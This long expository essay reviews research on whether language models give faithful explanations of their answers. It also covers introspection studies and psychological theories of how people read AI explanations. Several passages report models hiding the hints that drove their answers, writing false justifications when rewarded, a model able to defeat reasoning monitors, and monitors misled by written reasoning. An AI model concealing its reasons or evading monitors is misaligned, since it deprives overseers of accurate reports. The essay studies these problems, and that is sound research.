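*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The question is whether Jordan wanted to be helpful or to take credit. Suppose the model answers "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the researchers add the word "secretly" before "stayed late". A faithful explanation would mention that secrecy fits better with wanting the credit. An explanation that left out the secrecy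 would be unfaithful, even if it sounded sensible.

In many experiments, researchers instead add a hint to the question. Suppose they give a model 100 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with a hint pointing to one of the options in each. The hint changes 40 of the answers. In 10 of those 40, the model's explanation mentions the hint, so its disclosure rate is 10/40, or 25%. In the other 30, the model gives different reasons for an answer it would not have given without the hint.

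A disclosure rate can mislead on its own. A model that mentioned the hint in every explanation would score 100%, even though the hint made no difference in 60 cases. Cheah and colleagues therefore count those cases too, and measure the correlation between whether a factor changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Here are two invented models with the same disclosure rate:

| | Model A | Model B |
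|---|---|---|
| Hint changed the answer, explanation mentions it | 10 | 10 |
| Hint changed the answer, explanation omits it | 30 | 30 |
| Hint made no difference, explanation mentions it | 0 | 15 |
| Hint made no difference, explanation omits it | 60 | 45 |
| Disclosure rate | 25% | 25% |
| Correlation | 0.41 | 0 |

If a, b, c and d are the four counts from top to bottom, the correlation is (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)). For Model A that is 600 / √(40 × 60 × 10 × 90), or about 0.41. Model B mentions the hint a quarter of the time whether or not it mattered, so its mentions don't help predict whether the hint mattered.

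The test counts a factor as a cause only if the result would have been different without it, so it can miss a cause that has a backup. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant who has both a low income and a short residence, and either would have been enough for refusal. She would still be refused if only her income or only her residence were increased, so the test would show that neither mattered. Researchers can change both at once, but with more factors there are soon too many combinations to test. They can also test only the factors they think of.

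An explanation can fail to mention a hint and still be partly faithful. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in a Brazilian magazine, describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the steps a model writes without being mentioned in them. For instance, a hint towards option B might lead a model to look for arguments for B and find one that decides its answer. Its explanation would describe that argument correctly but omit the hint that prompted the search. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures.

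### What models leave out

In April 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave hints to two models that write out their reasoning. According to Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it used one, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for their choices instead of mentioning the hints.

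Models look much more faithful when tested without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) looked for models that contradicted themselves on ordinary questions, for example by answering yes both to "Is X bigger than Y?" and to "Is Y bigger than X?", with a coherent argument each time. The rate of after-the-fact rationalisation in these models, all now old, was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Haiku 3.5, both small models, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did almost perfectly on this test after doing badly on the one with planted hints. The two tests count different things, and neither rate describes how faithful the model is in general.

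Training could also make a model's written reasoning less faithful. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as following a hint, the model could avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. In the second case, anyone who read only the reasoning might think the model was using the shortcut less.

Google tries to avoid this kind of training. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's safety report on the model: "we avoid training directly against our monitors". These monitors are programs that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. On his reading of the report, Argon's reasoning is legible by default, but Argon can often defeat such a monitor when it has an incentive to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks.

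Unfaithful reasoning can mislead AI monitors as well as people. The UK's AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, check records of another's behaviour in a simulation. Exame reports that Astra missed 19% of violations when it saw only the other model's actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI's documentation does not explain the difference or give the number of records, and in other experiments access to the reasoning helped monitors catch problems. Recent models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, as Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* found with questions that take two or three steps to answer.

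### Sarkar's argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that better training could not correct these failures. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model runs again and predicts a likely continuation of the text, as it would for any other request. A real explanation would have to draw on the training data, the weights or the internal activity that produced the answer. If the model cannot consult any of these while it writes, its text cannot reflect them and so cannot explain the model. In Sarkar's view, asking for the answer and the reasons together may improve the answer, but the reasons still have no link to the mechanism that produced it.

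Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they are about. He illustrates the harm they do with the New York lawyers whose brief cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and that he could find them in legal databases. Sarkar proposes that a model asked to explain itself should reply that it can't, and then offer arguments for and against its answer. These might help the user think critically about the answer even though they don't explain it.

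Sarkar correctly describes how a model writes, but his conclusion depends on the claim that the model cannot consult what produced the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so when it explains an answer later in the same conversation, the internal values it computed for the question are either still available or computed again. The model could in principle use this information in its explanation, but experiments are needed to determine whether models do.

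Sarkar's standard for an explanation is also very demanding. "I chose B because of the hint" can correctly state what caused the answer without mentioning weights or internal activity. If an explanation had to describe the mechanism, people would hardly ever explain themselves either. Sarkar himself notes that people seldom mention psychological or neurological mechanisms when they explain what they did, and that their explanations generally work well enough.

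### Training a model to describe its own computations

If Sarkar were right that a model has nothing to draw on, training it to report on itself should achieve little. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this with three kinds of explanation in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. For each kind, they used standard interpretability methods to find the right answers, trained a model on tens of thousands of examples, and tested it on new ones.

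In the first task, the model had to describe parts of its own internal representations. As a language model reads, each layer of the network turns each word into a long list of numbers. Researchers can find patterns in these numbers, called features, that are active for particular kinds of text. If a feature is active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". Li and colleagues inserted the feature into the model's input, where a word would normally go, and trained the model to produce the description.

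In the second task, the model learned to predict whether altering its internal activity would change its answer, and to what. The researchers ran the model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its internal values with those from a run on "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed from France to Italy.

The third task used the counterfactual test as training. The model received a multiple-choice question ending in a hint, such as "Hint: A", and had to predict whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what.

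Li and colleagues also trained other models to explain the same target model. If a model has privileged access to its own workings, it should learn to explain itself better than another model given the same training.

| What the model had to explain | Same model, trained | Different model, trained | Same model, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its features (score out of 100) | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
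| The effect of altering its internal values (% fully correct) | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| The effect of removing a hint (% fully correct) | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The target in the first row is Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, and the outsider is Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from Alibaba. They swap roles in the other two rows. Another language model produced the scores for features by comparing each description with a reference description, and its judgments matched people's about 81% of the time.

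Training made a large difference in all three tasks. Before training, Qwen predicted only 8.6% of the time that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it would about half the time.

The evidence for privileged access is more mixed. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, scored only 74.1 on the smaller Llama's features even when the researchers helped it convert the smaller model's numbers into its own format, and 63.9 without that help. But two close relatives of the smaller model, an earlier version and one trained to follow instructions, scored about 77, no worse than the smaller model itself. Less closely related models may therefore have scored lower partly because the numbers were in an unfamiliar format.

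That doesn't apply to the hint task, where every model read the question as text. The gap there was 25 points, which makes it the better evidence that a model can have information about itself that is harder for others to learn.

Self-explanation also needed fewer examples. With less than 1% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%. Li and colleagues still regard such reports as a quick complement to other methods, and say people must check them by more rigorous means when the stakes are high.

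### Rewarding disclosure

Li and colleagues asked direct questions about specific causes. A bank's customer is more likely to ask why a decision was made and hope that the answer includes whatever mattered. Cheah and colleagues found that a model can learn to detect an influence without learning to mention it.

They worked with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and inserted either a random word, usually an adverb like the one in the question about Jordan, or an opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They first trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed their decision. The correlation between the models' answers and the truth rose from roughly zero to between 0.54 and 0.66. But when asked to explain their decisions, the same models still didn't mention the influences they had learned to detect, and often wrote that the word had not affected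 the decision.

The researchers then trained the models by trial and error. A model first made its decision. In a separate run, it received the question and the decision and wrote an explanation. It earned a reward if the explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the decision, or left out one that had not. The researchers had balanced the two kinds of case, so a model that mentioned every insertion, or none, would have earned the reward only half the time.

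After this training, the correlation between influence and mention was 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen with random words, and 0.66 and 0.61 with opinions. If a model mentions the insertion about half the time, a correlation of 0.66 means it is right in roughly 83% of cases. The skill carried over to question sets the models had not trained on, where the best correlation was 0.69.

A penalty for mentioning shortcuts would punish a model for admitting one it had taken. Cheah and colleagues instead rewarded the model only when its text matched what an experiment had shown about the decision. Developers can therefore train explanations without corrupting them if they have an independent way to find out what caused the output.

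The models also wrote these explanations in a new run after the decision, a situation in which Sarkar thought accurate reports were impossible. Their reports were far from perfect, but much too accurate to be unconnected to the decision.

The training carried over little to other kinds of influence, though. After training on random words, Llama got slightly better at disclosing the influence of opinions (a correlation of 0.18), but Qwen did not. Training on opinions helped neither model with random words. A bank that trained its model to disclose the influence of postcodes could not assume that it would also disclose the influence of surnames. The explanations also became shorter, especially when the model found no influence, so they may leave out context that a reader would want. The researchers looked only for forms of the inserted word, so they may have missed explanations that expressed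 the same idea differently.

### Explanations that keep up with behaviour

Training on explanations can change how a model makes decisions. Cheah and colleagues checked which insertions changed the model's answers only once, before training, so some of their labels may have been out of date by the end of training. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by having a trained copy explain the original model, but a bank would want an explanation from the model now making the decisions.

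Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested how a model explains its behaviour when that behaviour no longer matches the explanations it is trained on. For example, the original model might answer A with a hint and B without it, so the training explanation is that removing the hint changes the answer from A to B. During training the model's behaviour shifts, and it now answers B in both cases. A model that had only memorised its training explanations would still report that the hint changes its answer, whereas a faithful explanation would be that the hint makes no difference, which contradicts the training explanation.

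The researchers tried this on three tasks. The first used multiple-choice questions with hints. The second used stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, because models tend to judge a story more kindly if the user tells it in the first person. The third used requests that a model might refuse or accept depending on whether the user claimed to be, for example, a fiction writer. When the old lesson and the new behaviour differed, the explanation matched the new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time, respectively, although nobody had shown the model an explanation of its new behaviour.

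This happened only when the training also penalised the model for behaving very differently from the original. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted further, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one. Guo and colleagues think the lessons must stay mostly true of the model while it learns. When they varied the share of lessons that were true at each step, the effect appeared at about 70% but not at 60%. An experiment with different training speeds gave some evidence against this account, so other conditions probably matter too.

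The explanations a model learns from can even describe a different model's behaviour. When Qwen learned from explanations of Llama's behaviour, only 53% of which were true of Qwen, its own explanations still fitted Qwen better than Llama. However, they were 69% accurate, compared with 88% when Qwen learned from explanations of its own behaviour.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to answer nonsense questions about made-up subjects, on which it could have had no earlier habits, while training it to explain its answers to ordinary questions. Although it was never trained to explain its nonsense answers, it correctly predicted how a hint affected them 90.5% of the time. A second model, trained to explain ordinary answers but not trained on the nonsense questions, predicted the first model's behaviour no better than chance. The first model's explanations must therefore have depended on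 something it acquired along with its new behaviour.

To look for a connection between a model's answers and its explanations, the researchers copied internal values from one run of the model into another and measured how far each change moved the answer and how far it moved the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. So the model seems to use much of the same internal processing to give an answer and to report what affects it. This is good evidence of a real connection, though each model in the study learned only one kind of task, with one known cue to report on.

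### Whether the models look inward

A self-report can be true without coming from special knowledge of oneself. Nisbett and Wilson made this point about people, whose correct reports were often no better than an outsider's guesses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the disputed idea that models have privileged access to their own workings among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability.

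*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. The report must also come from a second process that represents those states as states, for instance as "my answer was a guess". The paper re-examines experiments that seemed to show introspection in models with no special training for it.

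In one of these, Ji-An and colleagues gave a model short descriptions of everyday acts, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. They measured the model's internal activity for each sentence and labelled the sentence by whether activity in a certain direction was high or low. After seeing some of the labelled sentences, the model predicted the labels of new ones well above chance, so it appeared to be reading its own activity.

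But this kind of activity correlates with the sentence's meaning, so a model might have learned only that one label went with bad behaviour. Singh and colleagues scrambled the good and bad labels before choosing which direction of activity to measure. The new labels still described the model's internal state, but they no longer matched anything obvious in the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. In another version of the experiment, a simple classifier given only the representation of the words before the network processed them did at least as well as the model.

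The same thing happened in a study of conflicting beliefs, in which a model that had learned that Paris is the capital of France was given a prompt saying it was Rome. The model had to predict from examples which belief was stronger in its own internal activity. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time on one measure, with three possible answers. A simple classifier given only the raw representations of the names "France" and "Rome", without the rest of the prompt or the network's later activity, was right 50% of the time.

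In the other kind of experiment, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added the pattern for a concept directly to the internal activity of Claude models and found that they could sometimes detect it. No outsider could detect the added pattern from the text alone, so the experiment meets the first condition. Singh and colleagues doubted that the models had recognised interference with their internal activity rather than just noticing that something was odd. They added trials that used the wording of the prompt to push a model towards a concept, without directly altering its internal activity. Four models with public weights often reported these as interference too, even when their instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey had used, which might have done better.

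Song and colleagues set a different standard, which Singh and colleagues summarise. A model's reports count as introspection only if they are more reliable than what an outsider could find out with the same amount of computing or less. Song and colleagues showed that some apparent successes fail this standard. It also rules out many trivial cases. For example, a small program might be able to infer the reason for a refusal from a loan application as well as the bank's model could state it. The model's statement might still be true, but the bank would gain nothing by asking for it.

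The trained models have trouble meeting this standard too. Li and colleagues showed that Qwen predicts how removing a hint would change its own answer much better than a trained Llama model does. But anyone with access to Qwen can remove the hint and run it again, which takes about as much compute as asking for a prediction and is always right. Qwen may make its prediction in a similar way, by working out an answer while ignoring the hint. Its predictions would then match its actual answers more often than Llama's would. Singh and colleagues make this point about an earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues, and add that such a model would have privileged access without a separate process for monitoring itself.

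One experiment is harder to explain this way. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh the features of a choice according to randomly generated numbers, then asked them how much weight they gave each feature. According to Singh and colleagues, the models reported the weights accurately, and the experiment had strong controls against inferring them from the input. A bank's model trained like this might give the age of an applicant's car three times the weight of income, which no outsider would guess from common sense. The models may have been recalling something they had learned about themselves rather than monitoring their decisions as they made them. That distinction hardly matters to an applicant if the reported weights are correct.

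The sceptics therefore have a strong case against the claim that models observe their own thinking, at least without special training. Their experiments do not show that reports from trained models are false, because they excluded models trained for the task. They did so because training might give a model a special-purpose mechanism instead of revealing a general ability. But a special-purpose mechanism that worked would be enough for someone who wants to know why a bank refused a loan.

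### What the training needed

Before Li and colleagues trained Qwen, it wrote fluent English but was fully right about the effect of a hint 8.9% of the time. Training raised that to 83.4%. The training data consisted of facts about Qwen, obtained by changing its input and recording what it did, and included no account of how people think.

Someone who believes that a theory of human thinking must come first could object that these explanations are very simple. "My answer would change from A to B without the hint" gives a cause, but not what the model considered, ruled out or was trying to do. That is true, and nobody has yet shown that the same training works for a long chain of reasoning. A theory of how people reason might help researchers decide which steps to look for in such a chain, but only experiments on the model could confirm that it took them.

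The researchers also relied on human ideas when they chose what to test. They tried a teacher's opinion and a story told in the first person because they already knew that flattery and deference can distort a model's answers. Similarly, a bank would have to suspect that postcodes mattered before it could vary them and train its model to report their influence. That suspicion could come from the history of lending or an applicant's complaint.

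## Whether a theory of the listener makes explanations work better

Even if a bank trained its credit model to report correctly why it refused a loan, the applicant might misread the explanation, as most of Xuan and colleagues' interviewees did. A theory of the listener would predict such mistakes and perhaps show the bank how to prevent them. DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, funded an attempt to build one.

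### The model that DARPA wanted

Eleven of the programme's teams built AI systems that could explain their decisions to military users, such as analysts searching large collections of images and video, or operators directing autonomous vehicles. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA asked it to summarise existing theories, turn them into a computational model, and check the model against the other teams' experimental results.

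The team reviewed the literature, but the programme's managers later concluded that the computational model had been "a bridge too far". The team instead produced a descriptive model, essentially a diagram, whose stages Gunning and Aha describe in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. A user receives the system's decision and an explanation. The explanation changes the user's mental model, their idea of how the system works. That affects how well they do the task and whether they trust the system at the right times.

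The diagram told experimenters what to measure. For example, at a bank they could ask loan officers whether they liked the explanations, test whether the officers could predict the credit model's decisions, and count how many of its mistakes the officers caught. But nobody could use the diagram to calculate how much a particular explanation would improve any of these measures, which was the point of a computational model.

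About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, a large number for a field where such studies are rare. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the rest worked alone. Gunning and Aha describe a plan to compare a system that gave full explanations with versions of it that gave partial explanations or none, and with a standard system that could not explain itself. This comparison shows whether explanations help. To find out whether psychology improves them, researchers would have to give one group explanations designed with a theory of the listener and another group explanations designed without one.

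A team at Berkeley planned a system that could have supplied this comparison. It would generate possible explanations without considering the user, then use a model of the user's beliefs to choose among them.

The psychology team's work also led to a mathematical model of how people learn about an AI system. *Development of a computational model of explanation to support Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mueller, 2020), a conference abstract written with members of the team, describes two ways of learning. People adjust their expectations a little after each result, and they sometimes stop to form and test a new idea of how the system works. For instance, a loan officer might gradually come to expect refusals for self-employed applicants, or might suspect that the system ignores their income and try a few cases to find out. The abstract reports no comparison with real users' behaviour,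 although DARPA had wanted a model that passed such a test.

Psychologists have since criticised the team's original diagram for assuming that users simply take in whatever explanation they receive. In an experiment about nutrition, people made better decisions and learned more when they saw the AI's explanation without its recommendation than when they saw both, probably because they had to think harder about the answer. A designer who followed the diagram would have shown them both the explanation and the recommendation.

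### Tendencies without numbers

Much of what psychologists know about listeners consists of tendencies. One is that people overestimate how well they understand things. Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and helicopters. The ratings fell after people tried to explain step by step how a device worked, and fell further after a question such as how to pick a lock.

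Asking users whether an explanation helped may not show whether it did. Warren and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation with an AI system that predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some users read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk fewer units, and others read that he was over the limit because he had drunk many. The first kind left users more satisfied and more trusting, but both kinds improved users' predictions of the system's decisions by about the same amount.

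People also hesitate to infer an effect from one cause when they can think of other conditions the effect requires. When people are told that if there was a lightning storm then there was a forest fire, and that there was a storm, most conclude that there was a fire. Far fewer do so after a reminder that a fire also needs dry leaves. An applicant who reads that two more years at her address would have got her the loan may have similar doubts, because she can think of other things a lender might require. The finding suggests that the bank should also tell her that she met the other requirements.

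Knowing of one cause can instead lead people to dismiss another. Someone who finds the lawn wet may think the new sprinkler did it, then drop that idea on hearing that it rained, although the sprinkler may have been on too. If the applicant already blames her old car, she may likewise dismiss a true statement about her short residence.

A designer can use such findings as a checklist, but they don't show how strong each effect will be in a particular loan refusal letter. The findings can also conflict. People often prefer one cause that accounts for several effects, but when researchers asked why China's population kept rising despite the one-child policy, people preferred explanations with more causes. To know which preference will be stronger in a loan refusal, the designer needs either an experiment or a theory that makes quantitative predictions.

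### Predicting what people read into a highlighted picture

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022), which DARPA partly funded, proposes a theory of the listener. The theory covers saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected an AI's answer.

On this theory, people first assume that the AI will label a picture as they would. They then compare the area the AI highlighted with the area they would have highlighted to justify each possible label. Suppose a picture looks to most people like a toaster, but the AI might have labelled it "quill". If the AI's highlighted area is more like the one a person would choose for "quill" than the one they would choose for "toaster", that person comes to think it more likely that the AI's label was "quill".

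The theory expresses this shift with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

new belief in a label ∝ prior belief × λe^(−λd)

Here d is the distance between the AI's map and the person's map for that label. It runs from 0, when the two highlight the same areas in the same proportions, to 1, when they do not overlap at all. The decay rate λ sets how sharply a mismatch counts against a label. Dividing each result by the sum of all the results makes the beliefs add up to 1. The exponential curve comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people's readiness to treat two things alike falls roughly exponentially as they become less similar.

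In the following invented case, λ is 2:

| | Toaster | Quill |
|---|---|---|
| Prior belief | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Distance d between the AI's map and the person's own | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| λd | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| e^(−λd) | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Prior belief × e^(−λd) | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| New belief | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The λ in front of the exponential is the same for both labels, so it cancels out. The person still expects "toaster", but with much less confidence. Someone who started at 0.70 would end at about 0.46 and switch to "quill", so the same map can change one person's answer and not another's. Only the difference between the two distances matters, so even a strange map would leave the belief at 0.80 if it were equally unlike both of the person's own maps.

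To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 pictures that an image-recognition network had labelled, 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. In a forward simulation test, participants chose which of two labels the network had given each picture. A group of 41 people saw only the pictures, and their average answers served as the prior beliefs. Another 46 people also saw the saliency maps.

To find out what maps people would have drawn themselves, the researchers asked 65 other participants to outline the part of each picture that mattered for the true label, and 72 to do the same for the alternative. The average outlines became the "own" maps in the formula, which left λ as the only number to adjust. The researchers set it using 88 of the pictures, tested the theory on the remaining one, and repeated this for every picture.

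People who saw no maps expected the network to be right 73% of the time, although it was right on only about a third of the pictures. Their predictions were therefore correct about 86% of the time when the network was right, but only about 33% of the time when it was wrong. The maps raised accuracy to about 47% when the network was wrong and lowered it slightly, to about 83%, when the network was right. On 33 of the 89 pictures, people who saw the map predicted worse than people who did not.

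The theory's predictions for each picture had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual success. Some of this correlation must come from the prior beliefs, which the researchers had measured on the same pictures. Removing the part of the theory about explanations is a fairer test of that part, and it made the predictions worse. The predictions also got worse when the researchers replaced Shepard's curve with one that did not fall steadily with distance, and slightly worse when they replaced the theory's measure of similarity with the sum of raw differences between pixels.

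A short theory, taken mostly from older psychology, can predict both when a saliency map will help and when it will mislead. It is not yet convenient to use, because for each new set of pictures someone has to find out what people expect without an explanation and which areas they would outline. Yang and colleagues hope that a program could eventually estimate the outlines. They also note that predicting a label differs from practical tasks such as finding faults in an AI system, and that the theory would need further testing on text and tables.

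### How people use rules and weights

People can read a saliency map at a glance, but other explanations require them to remember a rule or do a sum. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) modelled this mental work with CoXAM, a program that simulates a person using one of two common types of explanation. One type gives weights, and the user multiplies each attribute by its weight and adds up the results. The other gives rules in a decision tree, and the user checks one attribute after another against a threshold. Earlier studies had produced conflicting results about which type people find easier to use.

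The researchers first listened to 24 students think aloud as they used these explanations to predict a neural network's decisions about wines or mushrooms. With weights, some students did a rough sum, while others ignored the exact numbers and looked at which decision each attribute favored. With rules, they followed the tree from the top. The students also had to change one attribute to reverse the network's decision. Some worked the sum backwards, some adjusted a value by feel, some moved a value across a threshold in the tree, and some repeated a change they had made earlier. CoXAM can use all seven of these strategies.

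Its memory comes from the cognitive architecture ACT-R. Each item in an explanation, such as the weight for alcohol, has an activation:

activation = ln(1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂ + …) − mismatches + noise

Each t is the time since the user read or recalled the item. The simulated user remembers the item if its activation is above a threshold. If the threshold is −1 and there is no noise, a user who read the weight for alcohol 100 seconds ago and again 4 seconds ago remembers it, because the sum is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and its logarithm is about −0.5. If the user read it only once, 100 seconds ago, the activation is about −2.3 and the user does not remember it.

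The "mismatches" term counts the ways an item differs from what the user is trying to recall. It lets the program retrieve a similar but wrong item, as people sometimes do. One student, for example, compared a value with 0.56, the threshold from another part of the tree, instead of the correct 0.72.

CoXAM chooses a strategy by weighing accuracy against effort:

value = chance of a correct answer − γ × time taken

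The number γ measures how much the user minds spending time. On the wine data, going by feel with weights was slightly more accurate for the simulated users than following the tree, but it took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.1. Suppose the chances of success were 74% and 72%, and γ was 0.02 per second. Going by feel would be worth 0.74 − 0.22 = 0.52 and following the tree 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54, so the user would follow the tree. CoXAM doesn't have these chances in advance, so it learns by trial and error which strategies tend to be worth more, starting with practice on four other datasets.

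Bin Rawshan and colleagues then collected 27,600 trials from 340 people online. Each person learned from weights, rules or a mixture, and could see the explanation on only some trials. People who used rules did much worse from memory. On the mushrooms, their predictions were right 78.7% of the time with the rules in view and 63.9% without. For people who used weights, seeing the weights made no significant difference.

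Neither type of explanation was better overall. People did better with rules than with weights on the mushrooms when they could see the explanation (78.7% versus 65.6%), but better with weights on the wines when they worked from memory (72.3% versus 63.9%). Reversing a decision was harder than predicting one, and on the wines people succeeded at reversing 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. These differences may explain why earlier studies disagreed. They also matter to a bank, because an applicant can keep a letter in front of her, while a busy loan officer may have to rely on memory.

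The researchers fitted CoXAM to each participant and compared it with simpler models, such as one that simulated a user following the decision tree with occasional slips. CoXAM fitted people's predictions better in every comparison. However, one simpler model, the tree-follower on the mushroom rules, scored better than CoXAM on a measure that penalises additional adjustable parameters.

Across 12 combinations of data, explanation type and visibility, the simulated users' success at predicting decisions correlated at 0.91 with real users' success and was typically within about 2 percentage points of it. For reversing decisions, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error was about 5.5 points. This is impressive for such different tasks, but the researchers had fitted CoXAM to the same people whose results it reproduced. Predicting how new people will do with a new explanation would be a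 harder test.

The large study also recorded people's answers but not how they reached them. For example, CoXAM attributes about 43% of the attempts to reverse a decision with rules to people repeating an earlier change. This figure is inferred from the model, though the students who thought aloud had shown that people do repeat earlier changes.

The researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so the results describe people who understood the display from the start, and many bank customers might not understand it. The study also covered only tables with six attributes and decisions with two possible outcomes.

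CoXAM supports the idea that a partial theory can be useful. It uses ACT-R's account of memory without the rest of the architecture, and adds seven strategies that Bin Rawshan and colleagues found by listening to two dozen students. They present CoXAM as a way to form hypotheses and avoid wasted experiments, but write that studies with real users remain essential.

The researchers also suggest two ways CoXAM could improve explanations. On the wines, simulated users who went by feel were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 48.1% for those who did rough sums, so a short tutorial could teach people to go by feel. Designers could also use CoXAM to find and leave out attributes that take users more effort than they are worth. The researchers did not test either suggestion on people.

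### From predicting understanding to improving it

Designers who can predict what listeners will understand can use those predictions to choose between explanations, but accurate predictions don't by themselves make explanations better. For example, a program could generate a hundred candidate explanations and discard those likely to fail. This works only if the theory is accurate about the candidates that remain and some of them are good.

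Popowski and colleagues succeeded at prediction without using explanations. They set three conditions for a predictable algorithm and applied them to 25 ways of ranking a social media feed. People were right at least 79.6% of the time on every algorithm that met all three conditions, and at most 61.6% of the time on any other. Meeting only one or two of the conditions made no significant difference.

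In the same experiment, 61% of people who saw an algorithm that met the conditions worked out roughly or exactly what it did, compared with fewer than 1% of those who saw the other algorithms. People who had exactly the right idea predicted correctly 97.5% of the time, so most of the difficulty seems to be in finding the idea. If so, telling people "this feed favours posts with a high proportion of commas" might help them a great deal, and an engineer who knew the algorithm could write that sentence without any theory of the listener. However, the people who found the right idea may have been unusually good at the task. For algorithms that combine several ideas, a full description might not help. Popowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which showing people how a model worked could make their predictions worse.

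To test whether a theory produces better explanations, researchers have to use it to choose explanations. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, did this by treating the explainer as a teacher. For each picture, a program considers sets of example pictures and estimates how likely a simulated learner would be to give the AI's answer after seeing each set. The probability that it chooses a set is proportional to this estimate, so it is three times as likely to choose a set that gives the learner a 90% chance of reaching the AI's answer as one that gives a 30% chance.

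In one trial, the AI had labelled a picture of a barn "flagpole". Participants saw two other barns and two flagpoles that the program had chosen, with highlighting on all the pictures. They then had to say which label the AI had given. The researchers compared 66 people who saw such explanations with 76 who saw none:

| Correct predictions | No explanation | Chosen examples and highlighting |
|---|---|---|
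| When the AI was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the AI was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All trials | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The explanations mostly helped people notice the AI's mistakes, but they also made people doubt some of its correct decisions. The overall gain depends on how often the AI is wrong, and in this experiment it was wrong twice as often as it was right. If the results in the first two rows of the table were the same for an AI that was right nine times out of ten, the explanations would lower people's overall success from about 80% to about 75%. A bank might accept that drop, since catching a wrong refusal could matter more than correctly predicting a sound one.

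These results show that the chosen explanations were better than none, but not that the model of the listener caused the improvement, because any examples with highlighting might have made people more cautious. The researchers did include groups who saw randomly picked examples, which is close to the comparison needed. In a separate study, people preferred the chosen examples to random or misleading ones by a small but reliable margin. But preference is weak evidence. Users of the drink-driving system preferred one explanation even though it taught them no more than the other.

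The simulated learner was also hardly a theory of human thinking, since it was a slightly modified copy of the kind of network that had labelled the pictures. Yang and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier study, wrote a year later that the learner's predictions showed the right general pattern but correlated only weakly with people's judgments. Their psychological theory was meant to do better, and it did predict people's answers well. But they used it to predict reactions to saliency maps they had already made by the earlier method, not to make new ones.

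So none of these studies compares explanations designed with a tested theory of human listeners against the best that a competent designer could produce without one. Random examples are a weak baseline. A bank could run the harder comparison by giving two teams the same true facts about its credit model's decisions. One team would write letters using the theory, and the other would use its own judgement and a few rounds of testing on applicants. The bank would see which letters better helped new applicants predict the model's decisions, and how many rounds of testing each team had needed. The theory might be worth having even if the letters were equally good, provided it saved enough testing.

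Narrower findings from psychology have done better than general accounts of the listener. Xuan and colleagues' chatbot, which relied on a single finding about learning, helped people avoid misreading explanations.

Like Miller's findings, Bayesian Teaching could help a bank deceive people. The program needs only a target answer, and it searches for examples that lead the learner to that answer, whether or not the AI gave it. The researchers used the same measure of helpfulness to pick the misleading examples for their study of preferences.

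## Whether a theory of human thinking is within reach

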